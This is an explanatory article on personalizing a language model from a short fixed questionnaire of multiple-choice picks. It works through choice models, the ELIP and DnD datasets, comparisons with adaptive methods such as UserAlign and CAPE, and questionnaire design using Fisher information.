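# Personalizing a language model from a short, fixed questionnaire

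## The problem and the concepts it needs

Personalizing a language model means changing what it writes so that it suits one particular person. Most companies give every user the same chatbot, although a ten-year-old and an engineering student who ask it the same question want different answers. One way to find out what a person wants is a short multiple-choice questionnaire. The person reads a question with several ready-made answers, picks the best one and does this a few dozen times, and the developer adapts the model to the picks. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, named this problem Personalized Preference Alignment with Limited Data, or PPALLI. ("Alignment" is the field's word for fitting a model's behavior to what people want from it.)

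Their paper came with a questionnaire called ELIP, short for "Explain Like I Prefer". One of its 100 questions is "What is civil engineering?", and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote four responses to it:

- Response 1: a neutral one-sentence definition, with roads, bridges, buildings and water systems as examples.
- Response 2: a looser description of the structures that keep cities running, ending with engineers who "turn ideas into reality".
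- Response 3: a formal definition that brings in physics, mathematics and materials science, along with safety, efficiency and sustainability.
- Response 4: a playful picture of someone who builds "bridges that don't fall down", one of "the superheroes of construction".

Suppose a user picks Response 4. That one click gives the developer three comparisons, since the user preferred Response 4 to each of the others. It doesn't show how the user would rank the other three, or why they chose Response 4. Response 4 is funny, but it also uses easy words and imagery and avoids technical terms, and any of these could explain the choice. It is also the longest of the four, at 36 words against 26 for Response 1. A developer who looked only at length would conclude that this user likes long answers, but the opposite could be true. One of the eight user profiles in ELIP, labeled AAA, wants answers that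 are child-friendly, humorous and short, and none of the four responses is all three.

A pick also doesn't show that the user liked the response. In another ELIP profile, the user wants expert-level answers that are concise and funny. None of the four responses is both expert and funny, but the user must choose one, and will choose what Thonet and colleagues call the "least worse" option. In the data, that choice looks the same as one made by a user who loved the response.

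### A fixed questionnaire and fewer than 100 picks

A single pick reveals too little about what a user wants, so the developer needs picks on many questions. In PPALLI, the developer writes D contexts, where a context is a question, an instruction or a situation that calls for a decision. Each context has K ready-made responses, called options. The questionnaire is fixed, so every user sees the same contexts with the same options and picks one option per context. D stays below 100 because it isn't practical to ask every user for more. The developer must use only these picks, with no written description of the user, to produce a model that answers new contexts the way the user would like. To check whether it does, the developer keeps some contexts, called held-out contexts, out of the fitting.

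Four of the paper's five authors work at NAVER Labs Europe. The paper appeared online on 6 August 2025 and at a conference on natural language processing that November. In the experiments with ELIP, K is 4 and the method learns from 50 of the 100 contexts. The second questionnaire, DnD, puts characters from a fantasy game into 129 situations with three possible actions each, and the method learns from 64 of them.

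A pick among four options carries at most two bits of information, so fifty picks carry at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters. The language model that Thonet and colleagues adapted in their main experiments has about three billion adjustable numbers. Any workable method therefore has to assume a lot about what people's tastes look like and use the picks to determine only the rest.

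Personalizing from a fixed questionnaire assumes that a user's taste carries over from the contexts on the questionnaire to other contexts. This is plausible for preferences such as tone, but less so for others. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that the same person may want different styles at different times, depending on the purpose of the conversation. They also warn that one user's feedback is often too sparse for meaningful learning. PPALLI tries to overcome this sparsity with well-chosen questions, but it does not account for tastes that change after the user has filled in the questionnaire.

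### From scores to picks

To learn from picks, a developer needs an account of how a user's taste produces them. The usual account has two parts. The first is a reward model, a function that takes a context and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses the user would prefer. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model and replacing its output with a single score. A reward model is useful because it can score responses nobody has rated, including new ones from a language model.

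The second part is a choice model, which turns the scores of the options into the probability that the user picks each one. The standard formula is

P(user picks r) = exp(score of r) / [exp(score of option 1) + … + exp(score of option K)]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best option is the likeliest pick, though not a certain one.

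For two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the form most common in work on language models, in which the probability of preferring i to j is σ(score of i − score of j). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. For K options, Thonet and colleagues credit the economist Daniel McFadden, whose version dates from his 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Economists have long used models of this kind for decisions such as which car to buy or how to travel to work.

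In a small example of the formula, three options are each rated from 1 to 5 on two features, humor and technical detail. A weight vector describes the user with one number per feature. This user's weights are 0.5 for humor, which they like, and −0.3 for technical detail, which they would rather do without. An option's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. Option A, rated 4 for humor and 1 for technical detail, scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

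| Option | Humor | Technical detail | Score | exp(score) | Probability of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.47 | 0.63 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.28 |

These weights are invented, but their size is realistic. For the simulated user AAA, Thonet and colleagues obtained weights for 20 features, including 0.41 for humor, 0.40 for visual imagery and −0.16 for technical jargon. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also describes each person's reward as a sum of features multiplied by personal weights.

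The example also puts numbers on how much one pick reveals. Suppose the user picks A, which had a probability of 0.63. A user with the opposite taste, with weights of −0.3 for humor and 0.5 for technical detail, would have picked A with a probability of only 0.09. The pick is about seven times as likely from the first user as from the second, so it is decent evidence against the second. But now consider a third user who likes humor just as much as the first and doesn't care about technical detail either way, with weights of 0.5 and 0. This user picks A with a probability of 0.51. One pick hardly separates 0.63 from 0.51. The trouble is that the funniest option is also the least technical, and the developer needs other contexts, where humor and technical detail come apart, to tell these two users from each other. (Searching for the weights that best fit all of a user's picks is a standard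 exercise in statistics.)

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three does not change the probabilities. However many contexts there are, the choice model therefore cannot distinguish a user who likes all the options from one who dislikes them all, which is the "least worse" problem again.

Doubling both weights changes the probabilities to 0.82, 0.02 and 0.16, so larger weights describe a user who follows the same taste more consistently. The formula has no separate term for how much the user cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, since the user may strongly prefer one response or may just be breaking a tie. Many choices by the same person between the same two responses would reveal the gap between the responses' scores. For example, someone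 who chooses A over C 69% of the time has a gap of 0.8. In PPALLI, nobody answers the same context repeatedly, so the repeated observations have to come from features shared across contexts. A joke about bridges and a joke about taxes, for instance, count as two observations of one taste for humor.

*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys the standard explanation for the randomness in a user's choices. On each occasion, the user's liking for an option is its score plus a random disturbance, and the user chooses the option they like most. If the disturbances are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (which McFadden calls Weibull), the choice probabilities exactly match the formula. McFadden also notes that the mathematics is the same if each person's tastes are fixed and the randomness comes from drawing different people from a population. For a questionnaire filled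 in by one user, only the first interpretation makes sense.

The formula has a well-known defect, which McFadden illustrates with bicycles and a pony. People who are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony are also offered a second bicycle, identical except for its color. We would expect half of them still to take the pony, but the formula gives each of the three options a third, because it keeps the odds between any two options the same whatever else is on the list. Similarly, if a near-copy of A is added to a questionnaire with options A, B and C, the formula raises the share of users choosing a funny answer from 0.63 to 0.77. Real users might well keep choosing a funny answer 63% of the time and split those picks between the two copies. A developer who fitted the formula to their picks would then estimate the gap between A and C at about 0.1 instead of the true 0.8, and would underrate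 how much these users like humor. Responses 1 and 2 on civil engineering are both plain descriptions with similar examples, so they are perhaps close enough for this to matter a little.

### Fine-tuning, and the average user

A reward model only scores text. To change what the language model writes, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a context with a good response, and training makes those responses more probable. With a questionnaire, this method trains the model only on the options the user picked.

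Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also learns from the rejected options. It trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, so one pick among four options supplies three pairs. Let m be the logarithm of the chosen response's probability minus that of the rejected one. The version in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) minimizes −log σ(β × (m under the new model − m under the starting model)), where β is a positive constant. The σ term is the Bradley-Terry formula with changes in the model's own log probabilities, scaled by β, as the scores, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

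Both techniques are also used in ordinary alignment, where the aim is one model for everybody. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. They then train the language model to earn high scores without changing too much from its starting point. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that this treats all users as having the same preference between any two responses. Because users' preferences differ, the result is a compromise that Gölz and colleagues describe as the taste of a "mythical" user.

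A single reward model trained on pooled comparisons can fail to capture even the average taste. Suppose that 70% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 point of score, while 30% prefer B by 4 points. Averaged over everyone, B is ahead by half a point. Yet the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 2% of the time, so A wins about 52% of the pooled comparisons and the model ranks it first. The minority's strong preference has little effect because each pick counts once, however much the user cares. More data of the same kind would not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when tastes differ. Switching to DPO doesn't help either because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it removes the explicit reward model but offers no theory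 of whose preferences count.

Fitting a model to one user's picks avoids the pooling problem, because no other users' preferences are averaged in, but it leaves little data to fit on. According to Thonet and colleagues, even alignment methods designed to need little data rely on around 1,000 annotations, twenty times as many as one ELIP user supplies for fitting.

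## Choosing between a fixed questionnaire and other ways to learn preferences

Because each user gives so few answers, it matters how the developer collects them. Instead of filling in a fixed questionnaire, users could rate the model's responses to their own questions, describe what they want in a sentence or two, or take a personality test. A program could also interview them and choose each question based on their earlier answers, which is called adaptive questioning.

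These methods differ in who writes the contexts and responses, what the developer must already know about the user, and how much work the user must do. They also differ in whether the developer can compare one user's answers with another's. On ELIP, two users who click at random will agree on about 25 of the 100 questions. If two users agree on 60, they probably have similar tastes, and what the developer learns about one may help with the other. The developer can also read all 400 responses before any user sees them, and needs to rate each one only once for humor or technical detail.

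### Datasets with and without shared questions

Thonet and colleagues compared their two datasets with five earlier ones. In substance, their comparison looks like this:

| Dataset | Same contexts and responses for all users | Preferences recorded for each user | User profiles that a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | Yes | No | Yes |
| PERSONA | No | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM | No | Yes | Yes |
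| Perspective | No | Yes | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | Yes | Yes | No |
| DnD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ELIP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PRISM contains feedback from over 1,000 real people, according to *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024). The participants wrote their own prompts, so the data covers what they wanted to talk about. But two participants rarely judge the same responses, so a difference between their ratings could come from their tastes or from what they asked.

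In PERSONA, a language model reads a description of an invented person and decides which response that person would prefer. Thonet and colleagues count PERSONA among the datasets in which the contexts, the responses or both differ from user to user, along with Perspective, which is used with a personalization method called Drift. This is easy to arrange for an invented person, whose description exists before the first question. A new customer has no such description, so Thonet and colleagues consider it impractical to collect preferences with contexts or responses customized to each user.

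The table's row for Personalized Soups conflicts with the paper's text. The text groups it with PERSONA, PRISM and Perspective, as a dataset with contexts or responses made for particular users, but the table lists it as having contexts and responses that all users share and no recorded preferences for individual users. If the table is right, a developer who wants to reuse the data could show the existing responses to new users and collect the missing preferences, but if the text is right, there is no common set of responses to show. ELIP reuses only the three dimensions of Personalized Soups, which are level of expertise, amount of detail and tone, and combines them to form its eight user profiles.

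PersonalLLM comes closest to what PPALLI needs. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight language models answer each one. Every user can judge the same eight responses to a prompt, so a developer could use 50 of these prompts as a fixed questionnaire straight away.

The weak point is the users, because a person reading a response written for one of them can't tell whether it suits that user. Zollo and colleagues created each user by drawing ten random weights, one for each of ten existing reward models. The user's score for a response is a weighted sum, as in the earlier example, but with the ten reward models in place of humor and technical detail. A weight of 0.5 on humor means that the user likes jokes, but the same weight on the fourth reward model means that the user partly shares whatever preferences that model learned in training, which nobody can put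 into words.

Zollo and colleagues show that their simulated users disagree with each other, though they do not claim that the users behave like real people. One response won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when a reward model judged on behalf of written personas. They also gave their users questions from opinion surveys and compared the spread of answers with that of the US population, which produced a match of 0.839, where 1 would be perfect. This is decent evidence that the users as a group resemble the population, but it doesn't show that any single user resembles a person.

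DnD and ELIP have readable profiles, but they don't have human users either. GPT-4o read each profile and made all the picks.

### Asking users to describe themselves

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they want. Many chatbots let users type standing instructions or choose a preset style. User AAA could write "explain things simply, keep it short and make me laugh", and the developer would learn more from this than from several picks on ELIP.

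*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) calls such statements explicit preferences and represents them as a vector of weights from −1 to 1, which the user supplies directly. Implicit preferences are ones a developer has to infer, for example from old conversations, demographic details or clicks.

An accurate description of a user can help a lot with personalization. Thonet and colleagues gave GPT-4o the written profile of each simulated user and asked it for responses to suit that user. On a five-point scale for personalization, these scored 0.82 points higher than the responses of the small model they wanted to adapt. The best version of their own method, which learned only from picks, gained 0.51 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model and the profile describes the simulated user completely. Still, it suggests that developers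 should not make people answer 50 questions about something they could state directly.

ELIP's users differ on three dimensions with two settings each, so three direct questions, or one choice from a menu of eight presets, would identify any user's profile. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that these simple profiles may not capture how rich and variable real preferences are.

Picks help because people often can't describe what they like. Thonet and colleagues point out that preferences are hard to put into words accurately, and that the model may misunderstand them. "Make it less formal" could mean shorter sentences, more jokes or fewer technical terms. A reader may also know at once that they dislike an answer without knowing why. Presets are less open to misunderstanding, but they limit the user to styles the developer thought of.

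### Personality tests

A personality test is also a fixed questionnaire, but it asks about the person instead of about a model's responses. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) used the IPIP-NEO-120, which has 120 statements about behavior. People rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The test takes 10 to 20 minutes and measures five broad traits, often called the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to be anxious). Everyone answers the same items, so the results are easy to compare. Zhu and colleagues assembled answers from 307,313 volunteers who took the test online between 1998 and 2019.

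In one study, researchers adapted a language model to one person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire, then had it fill in a 300-item version that included the original 120. At best, its answers differed from the person's own by an average of about 0.9 points per item. This measures how well the model imitates the user, but users may not want an assistant that shares their traits, such as anxiety.

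Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, deal with this problem by treating neuroticism differently from the other four traits. They assume that conscientious people prefer structured tools and open people prefer new experiences, so the preference matches the trait. Anxious people instead look for safety. Given a choice between a 45-minute layover and a three-hour one, they take the three hours, while a more relaxed traveler takes the short layover and risks having to rush.

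Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on 1,200 synthetic pairs of a preference and a question. Without any information about the user, a language model picked the right one of four options 26% of the time. When it saw preferences on other topics that reflected the same trait, it was right 63% of the time. This is weak evidence that traits predict what real people want, because Zhao and colleagues had generated the preferences from the traits. They also recruited 15 annotators, who took a personality test and then answered questions matched to their strongest traits. The annotators approved of the predicted option 91% of the time, which is more encouraging, but the group was small.

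The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Each human evaluator took the 120-item test, and the researchers built one assistant from the answers and another from their reverse. The evaluators then compared both assistants with the original model on 300 general prompts. The matched assistant did much better than the mismatched one, but against the original model it won 38% of the time, tied 31% and lost 31%. A personality test of this length therefore gave only a small improvement over no personalization.

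### Comparing answers to the user's own question

Adaptive methods can start from something the user actually wants to know. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, developed one called UserAlign. It works in five steps:

1. The user types a question, such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?"
2. A language model writes 20 candidate answers. For half of them, it first thinks of different interests that people might have and then writes an answer for each, so that the candidates vary.
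3. The program describes each answer by a list of numbers and the user by a weight vector, and it assumes a Bradley-Terry model.
4. It takes the answer that looks best under its current estimate of the weights. Then it searches all the weight vectors that still fit the user's choices for the one under which some other answer would beat the current favorite by the most.
5. If even this largest possible margin is below a threshold, the program stops and returns the favorite. Otherwise, the user compares the two answers and the program goes back to step 4.

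In one of the paper's tests, the numbers in step 3 stand for how spicy and how plant-based a dish is, each from −1 to 1. Here are four of the paper's dishes with invented ratings:

| Dish | Spicy | Plant-based |
|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ribeye steak | −0.6 | −1 |
| Vegetable risotto | −0.8 | 1 |
| Roast chicken | −0.9 | −0.7 |

Let s be the user's weight for spice and p the weight for plant-based food. Suppose the program starts with the curry as its best guess. It first compares the curry with the steak, which could beat it by the most because it differs most from the curry. The user prefers the curry, so 0.8s + p > −0.6s − p, which simplifies to 1.4s + 2p > 0. Of the remaining dishes, the risotto could now beat the curry by the most, since someone who likes vegetables and hates spice would much prefer it. The user picks the risotto, which means that s is negative. Together,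 the two answers imply that p > 0.7|s|, so the user dislikes spice and likes plant-based food more than 0.7 times as strongly. Nobody with this taste would choose the roast chicken over the risotto, so the program recommends the risotto without showing the chicken.

UserAlign needs few comparisons because it assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Each answer rules out every weight vector that disagrees with it. Pădurean and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that allows for inconsistent choices, and they proved that it very probably finds an answer close to the best one. But on food questions with simulated users, the cautious version had not finished after 199 comparisons, while the version that assumes no mistakes needed about 11 with the same threshold. The proof doesn't cover this faster version, in which one mistaken answer can rule out the user's real taste. If no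 weight vector fits all the user's choices, the program falls back on its best estimate.

The paper's study with 960 people is a useful check on this assumption. Pădurean and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them worked on food questions and made 10 comparisons, and the other half chose among images and made 20. Some followed their own taste, and others played a persona from a short description. For half of the participants, UserAlign chose the pairs, and for the rest the program chose pairs at random. At the end, the participants compared the selected response with the model's default one, without knowing which was which. A session lasted about seven and a half minutes. The table shows how often people preferred the selected response to the default:

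| Task | Pairs chosen by UserAlign | Pairs chosen at random | A random response, with no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Food, playing a persona | 89.2% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| Images, own taste | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| Images, playing a persona | 90.0% | 81.5% | 46.9% |

The people who followed their own taste are the more realistic test. For them, UserAlign scored 9 points higher than random pairs on food and 3 points higher on images. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of three to four points, so the difference on images could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from asking any questions at all, as even random pairs raised the rate on food from 44% to 77%.

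### Asking a few direct questions

Another adaptive method asks users directly which qualities they want in a response, without showing them any responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail, the patient wants plain advice, and neither will say so unprompted. A task may have dozens of relevant qualities, but a typical user cares about only a few (on average, two to four out of 20 to 30 in the paper's tests), so random questions will mostly be about qualities the user doesn't care about.

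The CAPE method relies on preferences tending to go together. Before it interacts with a user, it learns from the complete preference profiles of many other users. For example, it may learn that people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. The main version uses a form of linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, so it does not need a large neural network.

With a new user, CAPE updates its beliefs after each answer by Bayes' rule. The simplest way to see how this works is a variant in which each user belongs to one of several types. Suppose there are two equally common types, casual and formal. CAPE asks how much the user wants a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. A casual user answers "1" with a probability of 0.1 and a formal user with a probability of 0.6. If the user answers "1", the probability that they are formal rises from 0.5 to

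(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

CAPE can now make a good guess about formal definitions and other qualities it hasn't asked about. It can also estimate how much a question is likely to reduce the uncertainty about the user's type, which is one bit at the start. Learning whether the user answers "1" to the question about tone would remove about 0.2 bits on average, while a question that both types answer in the same way would remove none. In one version, CAPE asks the question expected to remove the most. After five questions, it predicts the user's full profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the response.

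Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning questions. CAPE scored 80.8% on average, on a scale where 0% is a generic response and 100% is a response written with full knowledge of the user's profile. The main competitor, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, scored 68.5%. To reach the same score as CAPE, it needed 2.5 times as many questions on mathematics, 7 times as many on medicine and over 15 times as many on commonsense and social reasoning.

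These figures overstate the benefit of adaptive questioning. Bose and colleagues also tried giving every user the average user's preferences, without asking anything. This scored 72% to 82% on the four datasets, averaging 75.5%. The competitor did worse than this, and CAPE's five questions improved on it by only about 5 points. The largest savings are on the two datasets where the competitor was furthest behind the average profile, so they mostly reflect the competitor's poor performance.

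Choosing the questions adaptively also mattered less than knowing which preferences are correlated. When CAPE asked its questions in random order but still used the correlations, six questions did as well as five adaptive ones. Without the correlations, its score hardly rose above that of the average profile, however many questions it asked. The best fixed list of six questions for a task must do at least as well, on average, as six random ones, so a developer who knows the correlations could replace CAPE's interview with a fixed list one question longer.

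All the users in this study were simulated and gave consistent answers. Real people hesitate and contradict themselves, and it is unclear how well CAPE would work for them. But telling a chatbot to ask its own questions doesn't avoid the problem. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of such attempts led to responses that fit the user worse than a generic response did.

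### Is customized collection impractical?

Thonet and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a fixed questionnaire. A developer can write contexts or responses for a particular user only if they already know something about that user. Asking users to do more of the work, for example by writing the responses they would like, takes users time and effort.

UserAlign shows that the first reason doesn't hold in general. It produces responses to the user's own question without any profile, and the user writes only that question, which they would have typed anyway. CAPE also needs no information about the new user, but it does need complete profiles of many others. Bose and colleagues had 50 simulated users for each of 100 problems in every subject. A new company would have to collect such profiles first, perhaps with a long fixed questionnaire.

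Adaptive methods instead need computation during the session. Pădurean and colleagues report that for text, 20 candidate answers cost about one cent and each new pair took 0.13 seconds to choose, on a server with 128 processor cores. For images, 40 candidates cost $1.71, and choosing a pair took 0.87 seconds. A developer could pay one cent for an important question, but might not want to pay $1.71 every time someone asks for a picture.

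The larger drawback is the user's time, because UserAlign treats each question separately and carries nothing over to the next. Someone who has made ten comparisons to find a dinner recipe has to start again the next evening. A user answers a fixed questionnaire only once, and the developer can use the result for every later question. With 50 ELIP questions and four responses each, the user reads 200 responses, while ten comparisons in UserAlign involve at most 20. By this rough count, the fixed questionnaire requires less reading once the user has asked about ten questions.

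Fifty questions is still a lot to ask at the outset. The four responses to the question on civil engineering total roughly 120 words. If the other questions are similar, all 50 come to about 6,000 words, or 25 minutes of reading at normal speed. Thonet and colleagues used simulated users, so their results don't show how many people would finish or how carefully they would read the last ten questions.

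### What fixing the questions costs

A fixed questionnaire can't follow up on an answer. An interviewer who can't tell whether a user chose a response for its humor or its easy words can find out with the next question. The author of a fixed questionnaire has to anticipate the ambiguity and put the extra question to everyone, including users who have already made their taste clear. CAPE's results with random questions suggest that careful design can partly make up for this.

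A fixed questionnaire also can't cover each user's own topics. A nurse who mostly asks about drug doses may enjoy a joke about bridges but not want jokes at work. Her choices on general questions would then mislead the developer, and adding more general questions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

For some users, none of the options may be good. DnD has a character called Grog, a half-orc barbarian who likes to attack first and think later. GPT-4o wrote the possible actions, and Thonet and colleagues suspect that it made them too well-behaved for him. Even the actions marked as Grog's choices scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, while the average over all ten characters was 3.46. But when Thonet and colleagues fitted their method to his choices, the new actions it produced for him scored 3.30. His choices among poor options still showed the direction of his preferences, and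 the adapted model could go further in that direction than any of the options had. UserAlign can't do this because its final answer has to come from the candidates it started with.

The following table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Who writes the contexts | Who writes the responses | What the developer needs beforehand | The user's effort | Can the developer compare users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
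| Fixed questionnaire | Developer | Developer or a language model | Nothing about the user | Up to 100 picks, once | Yes |
| Users' own prompts (PRISM) | User | Language models | Nothing about the user | Writing prompts and rating responses | Hardly |
| Items made for each user (PERSONA, Perspective) | Developer, in some cases for one user | Language model, in some cases for one user | A description of the user | Picks or ratings | Only where items overlap |
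| UserAlign | User | Language model, during the session | Nothing about the user | About 10 comparisons for each question | Hardly |
| CAPE | User | Nobody, since it asks about qualities | Full profiles of other users | About 5 questions for each task | Yes, through the learned correlations |
| Personality test | Psychologists | Nobody, since the answers are points on a scale | Nothing about the user | 10 to 20 minutes, once | Yes |
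| Written instructions or presets | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing about the user | A few sentences or one click | Presets yes, free text hardly |

If users can say what they want, the developer should let them. A text box or a short menu takes almost no effort and can come before any other method. A fixed questionnaire is worth the trouble when users have tastes that are hard to put into words but apply to many topics, such as preferences about tone or level of detail, and when they expect to ask enough questions later to justify the time it takes. A questionnaire also has an advantage in products where someone has to approve every response in advance, such as an app for children, and in products with many users whose answers the developer wants to combine.

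For a single important request, such as a plan for a long trip, ten comparisons between actual candidates are probably a better use of the user's time than fifty picks on unrelated questions. CAPE's direct questions suit a company that has detailed profiles of existing users and whose new users can say, for example, how formal a response should be. They also suit tastes that depend on the task, since someone who wants rigorous proofs in mathematics and simple pictures in biology needs to be asked again when the subject changes.

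## Writing the questionnaire

Because a fixed questionnaire can't follow up on an answer, most of the work comes before the first user sees it. There are four things to do:

1. Choose contexts that different people would want answered in different ways.
2. Remove contexts that nearly repeat each other.
3. Write options that differ in several qualities, and make sure that the same qualities don't always go together.
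4. Decide how many questions to ask.

### The construction of DnD and ELIP

For ELIP, Thonet and colleagues took their contexts from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm 5"), a dataset of questions. They read randomly drawn questions and kept 100 that were open-ended and covered a variety of topics. A question such as "At what temperature does water boil?" would be of little use, because good answers are all much alike. A good answer to "What is civil engineering?" can be one sentence or a whole paragraph, and it can include physics or jokes.

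They then asked GPT-4o for four responses to each question, with some variety in complexity, length and tone. The eight users came from three choices with two settings each:

| Dimension | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for a child to understand | Written for experts |
| Informativeness | Concise | Detailed |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Cold and impersonal |

The letters in a profile's name follow this order, so BAA is the user who wants concise, funny answers written for experts. GPT-4o then chose one response to every question for each user, making 800 choices in total.

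For DnD, GPT-4o invented the contexts too. It wrote 200 situations in two batches of 100 within one conversation, so that it could see the first batch while writing the second. Many still overlapped. Thonet and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They dropped one situation from each pair that scored above 0.7 until no such pairs remained, which left 129 situations.

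GPT-4o then wrote three actions for each situation, all three together to avoid repeating itself. In one situation, the character finds a stone tower in a lush valley, where a reclusive sorcerer is said to live. The options are to approach the tower cautiously and look for traps, to call out and ask to talk, or to explore the valley first. Finally, GPT-4o described ten characters, each with a race, a class, a moral outlook and a background, and played each of them in all 129 situations, which gave 1,290 choices.

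One model therefore wrote the options and also made the users' choices. That was cheap, but it probably made the choices more consistent than human ones, since the same idea of what counts as funny shaped both. ELIP also has an advantage that a real questionnaire would lack, because its designers decided how the users would differ and could choose the questions to match. GPT-4o varied the responses in complexity, length and tone, which are almost exactly the three dimensions on which the eight users differ.

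Users may disagree about things that all the options on a questionnaire handle in the same way, such as whether to give sources or begin an answer with a warning. The developer can't learn these preferences from their picks. Before writing any options, a developer should find out what real users complain about or ask the model to change.

### Which questions are informative

Statisticians have a standard measure of how much an answer can reveal about unknown weights, called Fisher information. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, write it out for a choice among K options. Under the choice model, it is the covariance of the options' feature scores, with each option weighted by the probability that the user picks it. For two features f and g, the formula is

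information(f, g) = Σ p × f × g − (Σ p × f) × (Σ p × g)

where p is an option's pick probability and each sum runs over the options. If f and g are the same feature, this is the variance, which says how widely the options are spread on that feature. If they are different, it is negative when options that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

The example from the first section had three options, with scores for humor and technical detail of (4, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 2). The developer doesn't know a new user's weights, so it is natural to start by setting them to zero, which makes every option equally likely. The average scores are then 3 for humor and 2.33 for technical detail. The variances are 0.67 and 1.56, and the joint term is 6 − 7 = −1.

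These numbers form a 2 × 2 matrix whose determinant measures how well the question identifies both weights together. The determinant is the product of the two variances minus the square of the joint term. Here it is 0.037, which is very low because the funny option is also the least technical. A user who likes humor and technical detail, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, would score the three options 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1. They would therefore choose almost at random, like a user who cares about neither.

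Information from separate questions adds up. The developer could ask another question with the same pattern of scores, or one whose options score (4, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so that the funny option is now the most technical:

| Questions | Variance, humor | Variance, technical detail | Joint term | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first question alone | 0.67 | 1.56 | −1 | 0.037 |
| The first and a similar one | 1.33 | 3.11 | −2 | 0.15 |
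| The first and the one with the reverse pattern | 1.33 | 3.11 | 0 | 4.15 |

The new question is no better than the first on its own, as its determinant is also 0.037. But the user who likes both qualities now picks the funny, technical option with a probability of 0.67, while the indifferent user still picks it a third of the time. The two questions work well together because each reduces the uncertainty that remains after the other. The range of weights that fit the answers is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. Adding a question similar to the first cuts this range in half, while adding the reverse question cuts it to about a tenth.

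The difference matters even more on a full questionnaire. The inverse of the information matrix gives the approximate standard errors of the estimated weights. With 50 questions that all follow the first pattern, the standard error of the humor weight is about 0.92, which makes the estimate useless for a user whose true weight is 0.5. With 25 questions of each pattern, which take the same amount of reading, the standard error is 0.17.

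If all the options in a question score the same on a feature, the variance in the formula is zero and the question gives no information about that feature's weight. An option that nobody would choose, perhaps because it contains an error, has a pick probability near zero and adds almost nothing, so the options should be equally correct and differ only in matters of taste. A question also gives less information when its answer is easy to predict. For the user with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, who picks the funny option 63% of the time, the determinant of the first question falls from 0.037 to 0.016.

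The number of options also limits what a question can reveal, since a question with K options can provide information about at most K − 1 independent combinations of feature weights. Thonet and colleagues used 20 features on each dataset, so covering every combination takes at least seven ELIP questions or ten DnD questions. Eight DnD questions provide no information about at least four independent combinations.

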